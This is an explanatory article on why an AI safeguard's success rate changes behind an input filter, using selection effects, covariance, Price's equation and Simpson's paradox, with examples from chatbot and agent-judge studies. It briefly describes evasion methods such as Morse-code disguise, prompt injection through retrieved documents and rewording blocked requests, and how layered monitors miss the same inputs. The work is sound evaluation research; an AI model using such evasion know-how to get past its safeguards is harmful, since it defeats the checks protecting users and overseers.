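# Input Filters and Later Safety Layers: Why Success Rates Before and After Filtering Differ

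## The question and the two success rates

Companies that offer AI chatbots to the public often put several safeguards between a user's request and a harmful answer. The first is commonly an input filter, in which a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) scores each request and the system blocks those that score as harmful. The rest go to the chatbot's model, which is trained to refuse some requests, and the reply may then go through a further check. The later safeguards therefore handle only the requests that pass the filter, and their success rate on these may be higher or lower than it would be on all requests.

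A safeguard's success rate can change a lot even when the safeguard stays the same, so it is hard to tell whether a filter helps the safeguards behind it.

### One filter in front of one model

Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) tested the simplest arrangement of this kind in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*. They gave a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, 720 harmful prompts from two public test sets, 520 from AdvBench and 200 from XSTest. Their filter was Jev, a model that returns a probability for whatever judgement a developer specifies, in this case that a prompt is harmful. The filter blocked any prompt that scored 0.5 or more.

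They generated one reply to every prompt, stored it, and worked out from the stored replies what each arrangement would have delivered to the user. The model's reply to a given prompt is therefore exactly the same with the filter and without it, and the data cover even the prompts that the filter would have kept away from the model. Their published counts, with a little subtraction, give this table:

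| | Model refuses | Model answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter blocks | 188 | 510 | 698 |
| Filter passes | 5 | 17 | 22 |
| Total | 193 | 527 | 720 |

A *filter* is the first safeguard, which blocks some inputs and passes the rest on. The filter here, Jev, blocked 698 prompts and passed 22. A *later layer* is any safeguard that acts only on what the filter has passed. Here it is the model's own tendency to refuse, which acted on those 22 prompts. A *harmful input* is one that a safeguard should stop, and the test sets label all 720 prompts as harmful. A *miss* is a harmful input that a given layer fails to stop. The filter had 22 misses, and the model working alone had 527.

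The *marginal success rate* is the share of all harmful inputs that the later layer would stop if it saw them all, here 193 of 720, or 26.8%. The *conditional success rate* is the share that the later layer stops among the harmful inputs that the filter passed, here 5 of 22, or 22.7%. The *joint miss rate* is the share of all harmful inputs that both layers miss, here 17 of 720, or 2.4%. All three rates leave out harmless requests, which need to be counted separately. The same filter also blocked 24 of 250 harmless prompts.

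The model looks slightly worse behind the filter than alone, refusing 22.7% of prompts against 26.8%. The sample is too small to draw conclusions from this gap, since one more refusal among the 22 surviving prompts would have put the conditional rate at 27.3%, above the marginal one. The mix of prompts had also changed. XSTest supplied 19 of the 22 survivors, and the model refuses only 22 of the 200 prompts in the full XSTest set. Its refusal rate did not fall within either test set. On AdvBench it refused 1 in 3 prompts behind the filter against 171 in 520 alone, and on XSTest 4 in 19 against 22 in 200. A change in a layer's rate that comes from which inputs remain, while the layer itself stays the same, is a *selection effect*. Because the model's replies were stored, filtering could not alter them, so the change here must be a selection effect.

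Cognetti and Krishnamachari counted a reply as a refusal if it was empty or contained one of 14 refusal phrases, and as an answer otherwise. When one of them read 40 of the answered cases by hand, 34 contained harmful content and 6 were safe, so the count of 527 answers somewhat overstates the harm.

A working chatbot seldom provides such a complete table. *SAFESHIELD* (2026), a design for safeguards around small language models, stops processing a request as soon as it is rejected, so it never reaches the model. This is a sensible way to run a filter, but the operator can't tell which of the 698 blocked requests the model would have refused. The operator can observe the conditional success rate, given a way to tell which of the passed requests were harmful, but has to estimate the marginal one.

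Some systems send flagged inputs to a second stage instead of blocking them. In Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, a lightweight classifier handles the vast majority of conversations and escalates the suspicious ones for a closer look. A model behind a blocking filter receives only the inputs that were not flagged, so the second stage's success rate describes yet another population of inputs.

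### Why people stack safeguards

The usual picture of layered safety comes from the study of accidents. The psychologist James Reason (2000), in *Human error*, compared the defences of a hazardous system, such as a hospital or a nuclear plant, to slices of Swiss cheese. The slices include alarms, automatic shutdowns, people and procedures. Each has holes that keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm, because the next slice is solid at that spot. Harm comes when the holes in many slices briefly line up and a hazard passes through them all.

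Reason wrote that mishaps fall into recurrent patterns rather than occurring at random, and that the same circumstances can provoke similar errors whoever is on duty. He also described "latent conditions", such as understaffing or a bad design decision, which can lie dormant for years and leave lasting holes in the defences. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, instead describes the holes as opening and closing at random. He traces how the drawing of the model changed between 1990 and 2000 and finds that the last version dropped the causal pathways included in a 1997 version. Readers would have looked to those pathways for a reason why holes in different slices might share a cause.

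Much of the picture's appeal comes from arithmetic. Suppose a filter misses 10% of harmful inputs and a later layer also misses 10%. Out of 1,000 harmful inputs, the filter passes 100 and the later layer passes 10 of those, so two mediocre safeguards have a joint miss rate of 1%. A third layer of the same quality would reduce it to 0.1%.

The weak step is "a tenth of those", which applies the later layer's 10% miss rate on all 1,000 inputs to the 100 that passed the filter. Those 100 are not a random sample, because the filter missed every one of them. The step is valid under *independence*, meaning that whether one layer misses an input doesn't affect the probability that the other misses it. The later layer then stops 90% of the inputs that reach it, the same as its marginal rate. But it might miss exactly the 100 inputs that the filter missed. All 100 would then get through, making the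 joint miss rate 10% and the later layer's conditional success rate zero, even though its marginal success rate is 90%. Or its misses could all be among the 900 inputs that the filter blocked, in which case nothing would get through. In all three cases, each layer misses 10% of the 1,000 inputs. Layers show *positive dependence* when they miss the same inputs more often than independence predicts.

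Multiplying the success rates gives an accurate prediction for the Jev counts. The model answers 73.2% of all the prompts, so if the filter and the model were independent, it would answer about 16 of the 22 prompts that the filter passed. It answered 17. Multiplication is much less accurate for other pairs of safeguards. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) studied safeguards that check the actions of AI agents, such as deleting a database, before the actions take effect. Deployers justify stacking such checks by multiplying their miss rates. By this reasoning, a set of fixed rules that misses 13.4% of dangerous actions and an AI judge that misses 10.5% should miss about 1.4% together. But two AI judges that each missed 10.5% missed 5.2% together, while multiplication predicts 1.1%.

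Writers on AI safeguards generally know that multiplying miss rates assumes the layers fail independently, and many say so before they multiply. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, describe an attack in which a user's message tries to override the chatbot's instructions. In their illustrative figures, the model refuses 60% of such messages, an input classifier catches 70% and an output filter catches 50%, so 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 6%, of the attacks succeed. They then move the hostile instruction into a document that the chatbot retrieves. The input classifier does not have access to the document, so adding the classifier to the model only lowers the attack's success rate from 80% to 76%. Even where independence holds, a miss rate measured on one kind of attack cannot be assumed to apply to another.

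Multiplying the rates at which an attack gets past each layer quickly gives a small number. *CivicShield* (2026), which describes a seven-layer design for government chatbots, estimates that one attack spread over several turns of conversation has a 0.045% chance of success if the layers fail independently, compared with more than 90% against a single layer. It also warns that the layers may not fail independently, because an attack that gets past one layer that analyzes the meaning of a message may also get past the others that do.

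Engineers outside AI make the same distinction. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), on the Large Hadron Collider and its underground experiments, separates redundancy (having several barriers) from independence. It treats diversity among barriers as something that helps make them independent but doesn't guarantee it. Even a barrier that is wholly independent of the others can provide little protection if it fails too often or acts too late.

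Safety layers that seem to have little in common can still fail together. AHRQ PSNet's *Swiss Cheese Model*, an entry on a US health agency's patient-safety site, gives the example of an operation on the wrong side of the body. The precautions include labels on the X-ray, a mark that the surgeon signs on the patient when they first meet, and a last check against the records in the operating room. In the example, an emergency undermines all three because the technician hurries and mislabels the film, the patient is unconscious when the surgeon first arrives, and nobody has time for a proper final check.

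Despite this, layering remains popular, and for AI it is current official advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 100 experts, with an advisory panel nominated by 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU. It recommends defence-in-depth, which it defines by "multiple independent and overlapping layers of defence" and illustrates with a Swiss cheese diagram. Its technical example is a safety-trained model combined with input filters, output filters and content monitors. It also cautions that evidence on how well safeguards work across real uses is limited, and that attackers still succeed at a high rate. Because the definition requires independence, a developer who adds a second layer meets it only if the two layers fail separately, which has to be measured.

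The same structure occurs in software reliability, where engineers hope that separately written programs will not share faults, and in human inspection, where a second inspector sees only the items the first one accepted. It also occurs in arguments about catastrophe, where people multiply the chances that each of several successive protections will fail.

### Three questions in one

"Does filtering improve later safety?" can mean at least three things: whether total harm falls, whether the later layer's observed success rate rises, or whether the later layer behaves differently on the same input. In the Jev study, harmful answers fell 97%, from 527 to 17, while the model's observed success rate went down slightly. The model's behaviour on any given prompt did not change, because the study used the same stored replies throughout. Someone who read only the success rate would have concluded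 that the filter had made matters slightly worse.

A made-up case shows how far the answers can come apart. Suppose 100 harmful requests reach a chatbot, 50 in plain English and 50 in Morse code (a real trick for getting past safeguards). The model refuses 40 of the plain ones and 10 of the coded ones. Now put one of two filters in front of it, each of which blocks 50 requests:

| Arrangement | Requests reaching the model | Model refuses | Observed success rate | Harmful answers |
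|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100 | 50 | 50% | 50 |
| Filter blocks Morse code | 50 | 40 | 80% | 10 |
| Filter blocks plain English | 50 | 10 | 20% | 40 |

The model is the same in every row, but its success rate rises to 80% or falls to 20% depending on which requests the filter removes. Both filters reduce total harm, and the Morse code filter is more useful because it removes requests the model handles badly. The success rate ranks these two filters correctly only because they block the same number of requests. Jev lowered the model's success rate but still removed nearly all of the harmful answers because it blocked so many requests.

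A filter that only blocks inputs cannot increase the number of harmful inputs that get through, as long as the later layer treats each input as it did before. But the number can rise if the filter's presence changes how the later layer treats inputs. Suppose a human reviewer working alone stops 80 of 100 harmful requests. A filter then blocks 30 of them, and the reviewer, assuming the worst are gone, reads the other 70 carelessly and stops 35. The number getting through rises from 20 to 35. This is plausible, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists automation bias, people's tendency to trust an AI system more than it deserves, among the limits of human oversight.

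The reviewer might equally use the lighter load to read more carefully and stop 63 of the 70, or 90%. But the reviewer would also stop 63 of the 70 without changing anything if the filter happened to block 13 of the 20 requests that the reviewer would have missed. The observed rate is 90% in both cases, but the reviewer has improved only in the first.

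## When filtering raises the later layer's rate and when it lowers it

Whether a filter raises or lowers the later layer's success rate depends on which requests it blocks. Divide all the harmful requests into those the filter blocks and those it passes. The later layer would stop some share of the blocked requests if they reached it, and it does stop some share of the passed ones. Its marginal success rate is the average of these two shares, weighted by the size of each group:

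marginal rate = (share blocked × rate on blocked requests) + (share passed × rate on passed requests)

The later layer's conditional success rate is its rate on the requests that the filter passes. Its marginal rate is a weighted average of its rates on passed and blocked requests, so it lies between the two. The conditional rate is therefore lower than the marginal rate if the later layer does better on blocked requests than on passed ones, and higher if it does worse on them. The overall accuracy of the two safeguards doesn't affect which rate is higher.

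Rearranging the equation gives the size of the change:

conditional rate − marginal rate = share blocked × (rate on passed requests − rate on blocked requests)

In the Jev study, the model refused 22.7% of the prompts that the filter passed and would have refused 26.9% of those the filter blocked (188 of 698), a difference of 4.2 points. Because the filter blocked 97% of the prompts, it lowered the model's observed refusal rate by nearly the full difference, 4.1 points. If a filter had blocked only 10% of the prompts, the same difference between the groups would have lowered the rate by 0.4 points.

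### A thousand harmful requests

Suppose users send a chatbot 1,000 harmful requests. They state 800 of them plainly and disguise the other 200, for example as part of a story. The filter passes 5% of the plain requests and 60% of the disguised ones. The later layer stops 95% of plain requests and 50% of disguised ones, and within each type this rate is the same for requests the filter passes and requests it blocks.

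| | Plain | Disguised | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Later layer stops, working alone | 760 | 100 | 860 (86%) |
| Filter passes | 40 | 120 | 160 |
| Later layer stops, behind the filter | 38 | 60 | 98 of 160 (61%) |
| Both layers miss | 2 | 60 | 62 |

The later layer's rate falls from 86% to 61% because the mix of requests changes. Its rate on each type of request stays the same, but disguised requests go from a fifth of the original thousand to three quarters of the 160 that pass the filter. The later layer would have stopped 762 of the 840 requests that the filter blocked, or 91%. Weighting 91% by 0.84 and 61% by 0.16 gives the marginal rate of 86%.

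The filter cuts the number of harmful requests that get through from 140 to 62, even though the later layer's rate drops. Multiplying the two miss rates would exaggerate this improvement because it assumes the layers fail independently. The filter misses 16% and the later layer on its own misses 14%, which would give about 22 requests, roughly a third of the actual 62.

The two layers are independent within each type of request, but not across all requests. The same is true in the illustration by Darapaneni and colleagues if half of the attacks come in a user's own message, where the classifier catches 70% and the model refuses 60%, and half come in a retrieved document, where the classifier catches 5% and the model refuses 20%. The model would refuse 40% of all the attacks but about 30% of those the classifier passed. Multiplying the two layers' average miss rates predicts that 37.5% of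 attacks succeed, while multiplying the miss rates within each type and then averaging gives 44%.

### Swapping the filter's strengths

A filter with the opposite strengths passes 60% of plain requests (480) and 5% of disguised ones (10). By itself it stops only 51% of harmful requests, compared with 84% for the earlier filter. The later layer then stops 456 of the plain requests and 5 of the disguised ones, so its rate rises to 94% and only 29 harmful requests get through.

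The much less accurate filter therefore leaves fewer than half as many misses. Blocking plain requests adds little because the later layer already handles them well, whereas half of all disguised requests would get past that layer if the filter didn't block them.

A filter can give the later layer the highest rate without being the best filter, as the last row of this table shows. That row adds a weak filter that passes 90% of plain requests and 50% of disguised ones.

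| Filter | Harmful requests it stops alone | Later layer's rate | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 86% | 140 |
| Strong on plain requests | 84% | 61% | 62 |
| Strong on disguised requests | 51% | 94% | 29 |
| Weak on both | 18% | 90% | 86 |

The weak filter raises the later layer's success rate to 90%, but more harmful requests get through both layers than with the filter that lowers the rate to 61%. The number that gets through depends on how many harmful requests the filter passes and how well the later layer handles them, and the success rate measures only the second.

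The filters rank by how many they block of the 140 requests that the later layer would miss. The filter that is strong on disguised requests blocks 111 (79%), the one that is strong on plain requests blocks 78 (56%), and the weak one blocks 54 (39%).

Yang found the same pattern among real safeguards for AI agents. When handing an action to a human counted as a miss, a layer of fixed rules missed 13.9% of dangerous actions by itself, and four AI judges missed 13.3% on average. For each possible stack of three judges, Yang counted how many more dangerous actions the remaining judge or the rules would catch. Summed over the four stacks, the remaining judge caught 22 and the rules caught 86, a difference that could not be predicted from their similar miss rates.

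### The covariance formula

Real requests don't fall neatly into two types, so a more general version of the result gives each harmful request *x* its own chance *a*(*x*) that the filter passes it and its own chance *b*(*x*) that the later layer stops it. Write E for the average over all harmful requests. Then E[*a*] is the share that the filter passes, and E[*b*] is the later layer's marginal success rate.

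For a single request, the chance that the filter passes it and the later layer then stops it is *a*(*x*) × *b*(*x*). Averaged over all harmful requests, this is E[*ab*]. Dividing by the share that the filter passes gives the conditional success rate:

conditional rate = E[*ab*] / E[*a*]

The covariance of two quantities measures whether they tend to be high together. It is defined as Cov(*a*,*b*) = E[*ab*] − E[*a*]E[*b*]. It is positive if the requests that the filter tends to pass are ones that the later layer tends to stop, and negative if they are ones that the later layer tends to miss. Substituting it into the previous line gives

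conditional rate = E[*b*] + Cov(*a*,*b*) / E[*a*]

The filter raises the later layer's rate when the covariance is positive and lowers it when the covariance is negative. In practice the covariance is usually negative, because requests that are hard for one safeguard tend to be hard for others.

With two types of request, the covariance is the product of the two types' shares, the difference in the filter's pass rates and the difference in the later layer's success rates. Dividing it by the share of all requests that the filter passes gives the change in the later layer's rate, so a covariance of the same size changes the rate more when the filter passes fewer requests. For the filter that is strong on plain requests, the covariance is 0.8 × 0.2 × (0.05 − 0.60) × (0.95 − 0.50), or −0.0396. This filter passes 16% of requests, so the later layer's rate falls by 24.75 points, from 86% to 61.25%.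 Swapping the filter's strengths changes the covariance to +0.0396, but the swapped filter passes 49% of requests, so the rate rises by only about 8 points.

The joint miss rate equals the product of the two miss rates minus the covariance. A covariance of magnitude 0.0396 changes the number of joint misses by about 40 in every 1,000 requests. If the two layers missed requests independently, there would be 22 joint misses with the filter that is strong on plain requests and 69 with the swapped filter. The actual numbers are 62 and 29.

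Multiplying *a*(*x*) by *b*(*x*) assumes that the two layers' verdicts on any single request are independent. This assumption fails if both layers rely on one reading of the request by the same AI model, and that reading varies from run to run. A misreading would then defeat both layers, and the formula would need a term for this shared randomness. If each layer always gives the same verdict on the same request, *a*(*x*) and *b*(*x*) are each 0 or 1 and the formula is exact.

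Biologists use the same mathematics to describe natural selection. The geneticist George Price introduced Price's equation in *Selection and Covariance* (1970), and Gardner (2020) derives it step by step in *Price's equation made clear*. The equation splits the change in a population's average trait into two parts. The selection part is the covariance between the trait and fitness, an individual's relative contribution to the next population. The transmission part covers any change in the trait between parents and their offspring. The equation also applies to survival within one generation, and *The 'algebra of evolution'* uses it to study body mass in a wild bird population. The birds' average mass can rise because light birds die or because the survivors gain weight.

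The equation applies to a filter if passing the filter counts as survival and the later layer's chance of stopping a request is the trait. A request's fitness is then *a*(*x*)/E[*a*], and the selection part is Cov(*a*,*b*)/E[*a*], the term in the formula above. The transmission part is the average change in the later layer's chance of stopping each request it receives, which is zero if the filter doesn't affect how the later layer works.

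Keeping the two parts separate avoids mistaking a fall in the later layer's observed success rate for a decline in the layer itself. Suppose the filter that is strong on plain requests also helps the later layer, which now stops 60% of the disguised requests it receives instead of 50%. The later layer then stops 38 plain requests and 72 disguised ones, or 110 of the 160 that reach it. The selection part lowers its success rate by 24.75 points and the transmission part raises it by 7.5, so the rate falls from 86% without the filter to about 69% with it, even though the layer has improved.

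Price's equation can't predict whether a new filter will raise or lower the later layer's rate. Predicting that requires finding out which requests each layer misses. Some critics consider the equation empty because it follows from definitions alone. Gardner answers that it is meant to define selection and separate it from everything else, not to predict change.

### Extreme cases

A filter that blocks requests at random has zero covariance with any later layer, so it leaves the later layer's rate unchanged on average. If it blocked 84% of the thousand requests, the later layer would still stop 86% of the rest, and about 22 would get through both layers. With the filter that is strong on plain requests, 62 get through, even though it blocks just as many. The random filter does better because it blocks many more of the disguised requests, which the later layer handles badly. However, it would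 also block 84% of harmless requests, which makes it useless in practice.

If a filter blocks exactly the requests that the later layer would have stopped, it stops 86% of harmful requests and passes 140. The later layer stops none of these, so its conditional rate is zero and all 140 get through. The filter only does the later layer's work earlier, which might still save money. Running a safeguard twice stops more harmful requests only if the second run can give a different result. This can happen if the filter has the same chance as the later layer of stopping each type of request but makes its mistakes independently. It again passes 140 requests, 40 plain and 100 disguised, but the later layer stops 88 of them and 52 get through.

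Doctors face the same question when they repeat a test. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) examines a stool test for bowel cancer that patients took twice. A patient counted as positive if either result was positive, so the second test mattered only for patients whose first result was negative, just as the later layer acts only on what the filter has passed. The first test detected 9 of 10 cancers. If the two tests were independent and each had a 90% chance of detecting a cancer, together they should detect 99%. But the second test detected 8 of the same 9 cancers and missed the tenth, so its success rate was 8 in 10 overall and 0 in 1 on cancers the first test had missed. Ten cancers are too few to establish how much a repeat test would help in general.

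A fully complementary filter, the opposite extreme, blocks exactly the 140 harmful requests that the later layer would miss. These are only 14% of harmful requests, but blocking them raises the later layer's rate to 100%, so no harmful requests get through. Judged alone, this filter looks far worse than the identical one, which stops 86% of harmful requests but prevents no additional harm.

Complementary safeguards can block many harmless requests. Fanshawe and colleagues point out that two tests that always disagree on sick patients will together detect every case. If they also always disagree on healthy patients, every healthy patient will get a false alarm from one of them. An equivalent pair of chatbot safeguards would block every harmful request and every harmless one.

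If a filter is perfect, no harmful requests reach the later layer, so that layer's conditional rate is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. If the filter is nearly perfect, the rate is defined but can take almost any value. For example, if a single harmful request passes the filter, the rate is either 0% or 100%, depending on what happens to that request, and is very little evidence of how good the layer is.

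### How far the joint miss rate can range

The miss rates of the filter and the later layer, each measured alone, limit the share of requests that both will miss but don't determine it. Every request that both miss counts toward each layer's own miss rate, so the joint miss rate can't exceed the smaller of the two.

There can also be a lower limit above zero. If the filter misses 60% of harmful requests and the later layer misses 70%, they stop 40% and 30%. Even if they never stop the same request, together they stop at most 70%, so at least 30% get through. In general, writing *f* for the filter's miss rate and *m* for the later layer's,

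the larger of 0 and *f* + *m* − 1 ≤ joint miss rate ≤ the smaller of *f* and *m*

Dividing the joint miss rate by *f* gives the share of passed requests that the later layer misses, so these limits also constrain the later layer's conditional success rate. In the original example, *f* is 16% and *m* is 14%, so between 0 and 140 of the thousand requests could get through both layers, and the conditional success rate could be anywhere from 12.5% to 100%. The swapped filter passes 490 requests, and the later layer can miss at most 140 of them, so its conditional success rate is at least 71%.

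In *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis*, Pokharel, White and colleagues (2022) modelled COVID-19 testing with a rapid test that detects 70% of infections, followed by a laboratory test for people with a negative rapid result. The laboratory test detects 90% of infections when used alone. Their main calculation assumes that the two tests miss infections independently, so of 20,000 infected people, the rapid test misses 6,000 and the laboratory test then misses 600 of those. They note that the laboratory test will detect a smaller share of those 6,000 if the tests tend to miss the same people, and a larger share if they tend to miss different people. The laboratory test would miss 2,000 of the 20,000 by itself, so the pair could miss anywhere from none to 2,000. The laboratory test's success rate on the 6,000 could therefore range from 67% to 100%.

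When both miss rates are small, assuming independence gives a joint miss rate very close to the bottom of the possible range. If each layer misses 1% of harmful requests, multiplication predicts that both miss 0.01%, but the true figure could be between zero and 1%. The prediction can be too high by at most 0.01 percentage points, but it can be too low by a factor of 100. With miss rates of 10%, it can be too low by a factor of 10. The better the safeguards, then, the more the predicted protection depends on the assumption of independence. When nobody has measured the dependence between two tests, Fanshawe and colleagues recommend checking how the result changes across the range that the limits allow.

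In Yang's measurements, two pairs had nearly the same limits but very different results. The two equally accurate AI judges described earlier each missed 59 of 560 dangerous actions when handing an action to a human counted as a catch. Together they could have missed anywhere from 0 to 59, and they missed 29. If one judge filtered actions for the other, the second judge's success rate would fall from 89% to 51%. In the other pair, the fixed rules, which missed 75 actions, filter for one of those judges. The limits are again 0 and 59, but the pair jointly missed 7 actions, close to the 8 expected from multiplying their miss rates. The judge's success rate behind the rules would be 91%, slightly above its 89% alone, but a difference of one joint miss is too small to show that the rules raise it.

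Researchers often describe such pairs by the correlation between their misses, which is zero under independence. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, write the joint miss rate of two AI safeguards as

joint miss rate = *fm* + ρ × √(*f*(1 − *f*) × *m*(1 − *m*))

where ρ is the correlation. In the thousand-request example with the original filter, ρ is about 0.31. That is a fairly ordinary value, since Yang's six pairs of AI judges had correlations between 0.15 and 0.60. Yet it is enough to make the number of joint misses nearly three times what independence predicts. Correlations from different pairs are hard to compare because, as Alotaibi and Ahmed note, ρ can reach 1 only if both safeguards have the same miss rate.

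### Why a filter cannot add misses under fixed conditions

The filter that is strong on plain requests makes the later layer's rate much worse and misses many of the same requests as the later layer, but it still reduces the number of harmful requests that get through. Every filter does this if three conditions hold: the same harmful requests arrive with or without the filter, the filter either blocks a request or passes it on unaltered, and the later layer treats each request it receives as it would have without the filter.

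The filter can reduce the set of harmful requests that get through, but it can't add to it. If a harmful request gets through with the filter in place, the later layer received it and missed it. The later layer treats that request the same way with or without the filter, so it would have missed it without the filter too.

The argument also holds when the layers behave partly at random. For any given request, the chance that both layers miss it can't be greater than the chance that the later layer misses it, so the expected joint miss rate over all requests can't be greater than the later layer's own. A single run with the filter could still, by chance, have more misses than an earlier run without it. The argument also holds when some requests are more harmful than others, because the filter can't raise the expected harm from any request and so can't raise the expected total. This covers only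 the harm from requests that get through, and a filter that blocks many harmless requests may still do more damage than good.

The reduction equals the later layer's miss rate multiplied by the share of those misses that the filter blocks. For the filter that is strong on plain requests, this is 14% × 56%, or 78 requests in a thousand. Alotaibi and Ahmed use the same calculation to show that correlated safeguards can still be worth combining. The gain from adding a safeguard shrinks as the correlation grows, but it disappears only if the new safeguard stops nothing that the existing one misses.

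In practice, any of the conditions can fail. A sender may reword a blocked request until it passes, and a filter may alter a request before passing it on. The later layer may also check requests less carefully once a filter precedes it, like the human reviewer in the earlier example.

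## What is counted: harmful requests, all requests and mixed groups

The success rates so far count only harmful requests. A company might instead report how often its chatbot safely handles requests of any kind. Adding a filter can raise that figure while lowering the later layer's success rate on harmful requests, even though the layer itself has not changed.

### Adding the harmless requests

Suppose the 1,000 harmful requests from the earlier example arrive with 99,000 harmless ones. The filter that is strong on plain requests wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless requests, or 990. For simplicity, assume the later layer answers every harmless request it receives.

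| | No filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Requests reaching the later layer | 100,000 | 98,170 |
| Harmful requests among them | 1,000 | 160 |
| Harmful requests that get through | 140 | 62 |
| Later layer's success rate on harmful requests | 86% | 61% |
| Share of all requests it handles safely | 99.86% | 99.94% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0 | 990 |

The later layer handles a request safely if no harmful answer results, so its safe handling rate is

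safe handling rate = 1 − (harmful share of requests received × miss rate on harmful requests)

The filter cuts the harmful share of requests reaching the later layer from 1% to 0.16%, a factor of about six. The layer's miss rate on harmful requests rises from 14% to 39%, a factor of less than three. The product of the harmful share and the miss rate therefore falls, and the safe handling rate rises.

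When harmful requests are rare, this rate depends much more on what people send than on how good the later layer is. A layer that answered every request would still handle 99% of them safely without the filter and 99.84% with it. Without the filter, the layer in the example would handle 98.6% of requests safely if a tenth of them were harmful and 86% if all of them were.

The choice of denominator also affects how big an improvement looks. On requests that violate its policies, Anthropic measured a harmless response rate of 98.76% for Claude Opus 4.1, from August 2025, and 97.27% for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4. The newer model failed less than half as often, although the rates differ by only 1.5 percentage points. If 1% of all requests were of this kind, the difference in the safe handling rate across all requests would be only 0.015 points.

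An engineer needs the 61% to know how likely the later layer is to stop a harmful request that got past the filter. An operator needs the 99.94% to know how often a request that reaches the later layer leads to harm. It means about 6 harmful answers per 10,000 requests, down from 14. The relevant figure for total harm is the number of harmful requests that get through, which is 62 instead of 140.

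The 86% and the 61% describe different sets of requests, so comparing them can't show whether the later layer got worse. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two attack success rates (the share of attacks that get a harmful response from an AI system) can show which system is safer only if they estimate comparable quantities. They give the analogy of a medical study that compares three-year survival under the standard treatment with two-year survival under a new one. A larger sample would make both numbers more precise but wouldn't make the comparison meaningful.

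### Counting wrong refusals

A chatbot that refused everything would have a perfect success rate on harmful requests and a perfect safe handling rate, because neither rate counts wrong refusals as errors. The filter prevents 78 harmful answers but adds 990 wrong refusals of harmless requests. If wrong refusals count as errors too, the filter lowers the share of the 100,000 requests that the whole system handles correctly from 99.86% to 98.95%. On these numbers, the filter is worth having if one harmful answer does more damage than about 13 wrong refusals, which may well be true of instructions for making a weapon but may not be true of mildly rude jokes.

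More than half of the requests that this filter blocks (990 out of 1,830) are harmless. It blocks only 1% of harmless requests and 84% of harmful ones, but it receives far more harmless requests than harmful ones.

For these reasons, a success rate on harmful requests should be reported with a refusal rate on harmless ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same model, reports the two rates separately. Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics but gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, a difference that a combined score could have hidden.

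Either the model or a filter can turn away a harmless request, so a model that seldom refuses such requests can still sit behind a filter that blocks many of them. Fable 5.1, the public version, has stricter safeguards than Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic expects Fable's classifiers to keep blocking some harmless requests. Anthropic states in each part of its assessment which configuration it tested, so readers can tell whether a figure includes the extra safeguards.

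### Simpson's paradox

In the example of 100,000 requests, the later layer's safe handling rate falls on harmful requests and stays at 100% on harmless ones, but rises on all requests together. This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. The paradox is named after the statistician Edward Simpson, who described it in a 1951 paper, though Karl Pearson and George Yule had pointed it out around 1900.

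The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson’s Paradox* (2021) explains it with Simpson's own numbers, for a medical treatment given to some patients and not to others:

| Patients who recover | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 8 of 13 (62%) | 4 of 7 (57%) |
| Women | 12 of 27 (44%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| All | 20 of 40 (50%) | 6 of 12 (50%) |

Among both men and women, treated people recover more often than untreated people. In the whole population, however, the treatment seems to make no difference.

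The overall recovery rate is an average of the men's and women's rates, weighted by the number of each. Men recover more often than women with or without the treatment. Most treated patients are women and most untreated patients are men, so the women's lower rate counts for more in the treated group's overall rate. If the treated group had the same mix of men and women as the untreated group, 54% of its patients would recover, and the overall rate would show the benefit.

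The relationship can also reverse. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, a larger share of people with recorded cases died in Italy than in China, but within every age group the share was larger in China. Italy's cases included a higher proportion of older people, who were much more likely to die.

A reversal can happen only if the mix of groups differs between the two columns and the groups have different rates. It can't happen if every group rate in one column is higher than every group rate in the other, because each column's total lies between its lowest and highest group rates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites simulations suggesting that reversals are uncommon, occurring in at most about 3% of cases under the sampling assumptions used.

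Researchers running a clinical trial assign patients to the treatment at random so that both arms have about the same mix of patients, which prevents a difference in mix from reversing the result. A filter deliberately changes the mix by letting some kinds of request through more often than others. Anyone comparing a later layer's rate before and after filtering should therefore expect the mix of requests to differ.

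### A reversal behind a real filter

The Jev study contains such a reversal. Besides the single filter described earlier, Cognetti and Krishnamachari tested a tiered version. It blocked prompts that Jev scored at 0.9 or more and passed those below 0.3 straight to the model. Prompts scored in between also went to the model, but Jev then checked any answer the model gave, and the system withheld answers that scored 0.5 or more.

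This version let 59 harmful prompts reach the model, compared with 22 for the single filter. Subtracting and dividing the published counts gives the model's own refusal rate, before any check on its answers:

| Harmful prompts the model refuses | Alone | Behind the tiered filter |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 171 of 520 (32.9%) | 5 of 10 (50.0%) |
| XSTest | 22 of 200 (11.0%) | 7 of 49 (14.3%) |
| Both | 193 of 720 (26.8%) | 12 of 59 (20.3%) |

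The model's refusal rate goes up on both test sets but down on the two combined. The model can't have changed, because the study used stored replies. Someone who saw only the separate test sets might still conclude that the filter had made the model more careful, or less careful if they saw only the totals.

The total falls because both safeguards work better on AdvBench than on XSTest. Jev gave AdvBench prompts an average score of 0.98 and harmful XSTest prompts an average of 0.87, and the tiered filter passed 1.9% of the AdvBench prompts and 24.5% of the XSTest ones. AdvBench's share of the harmful prompts therefore fell from 72% before filtering to 17% among those that reached the model. The total after filtering mostly reflects XSTest, on which the model refuses much less often.

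To measure how much the mix matters, keep the model's original refusal rate on each test set and change only the mix:

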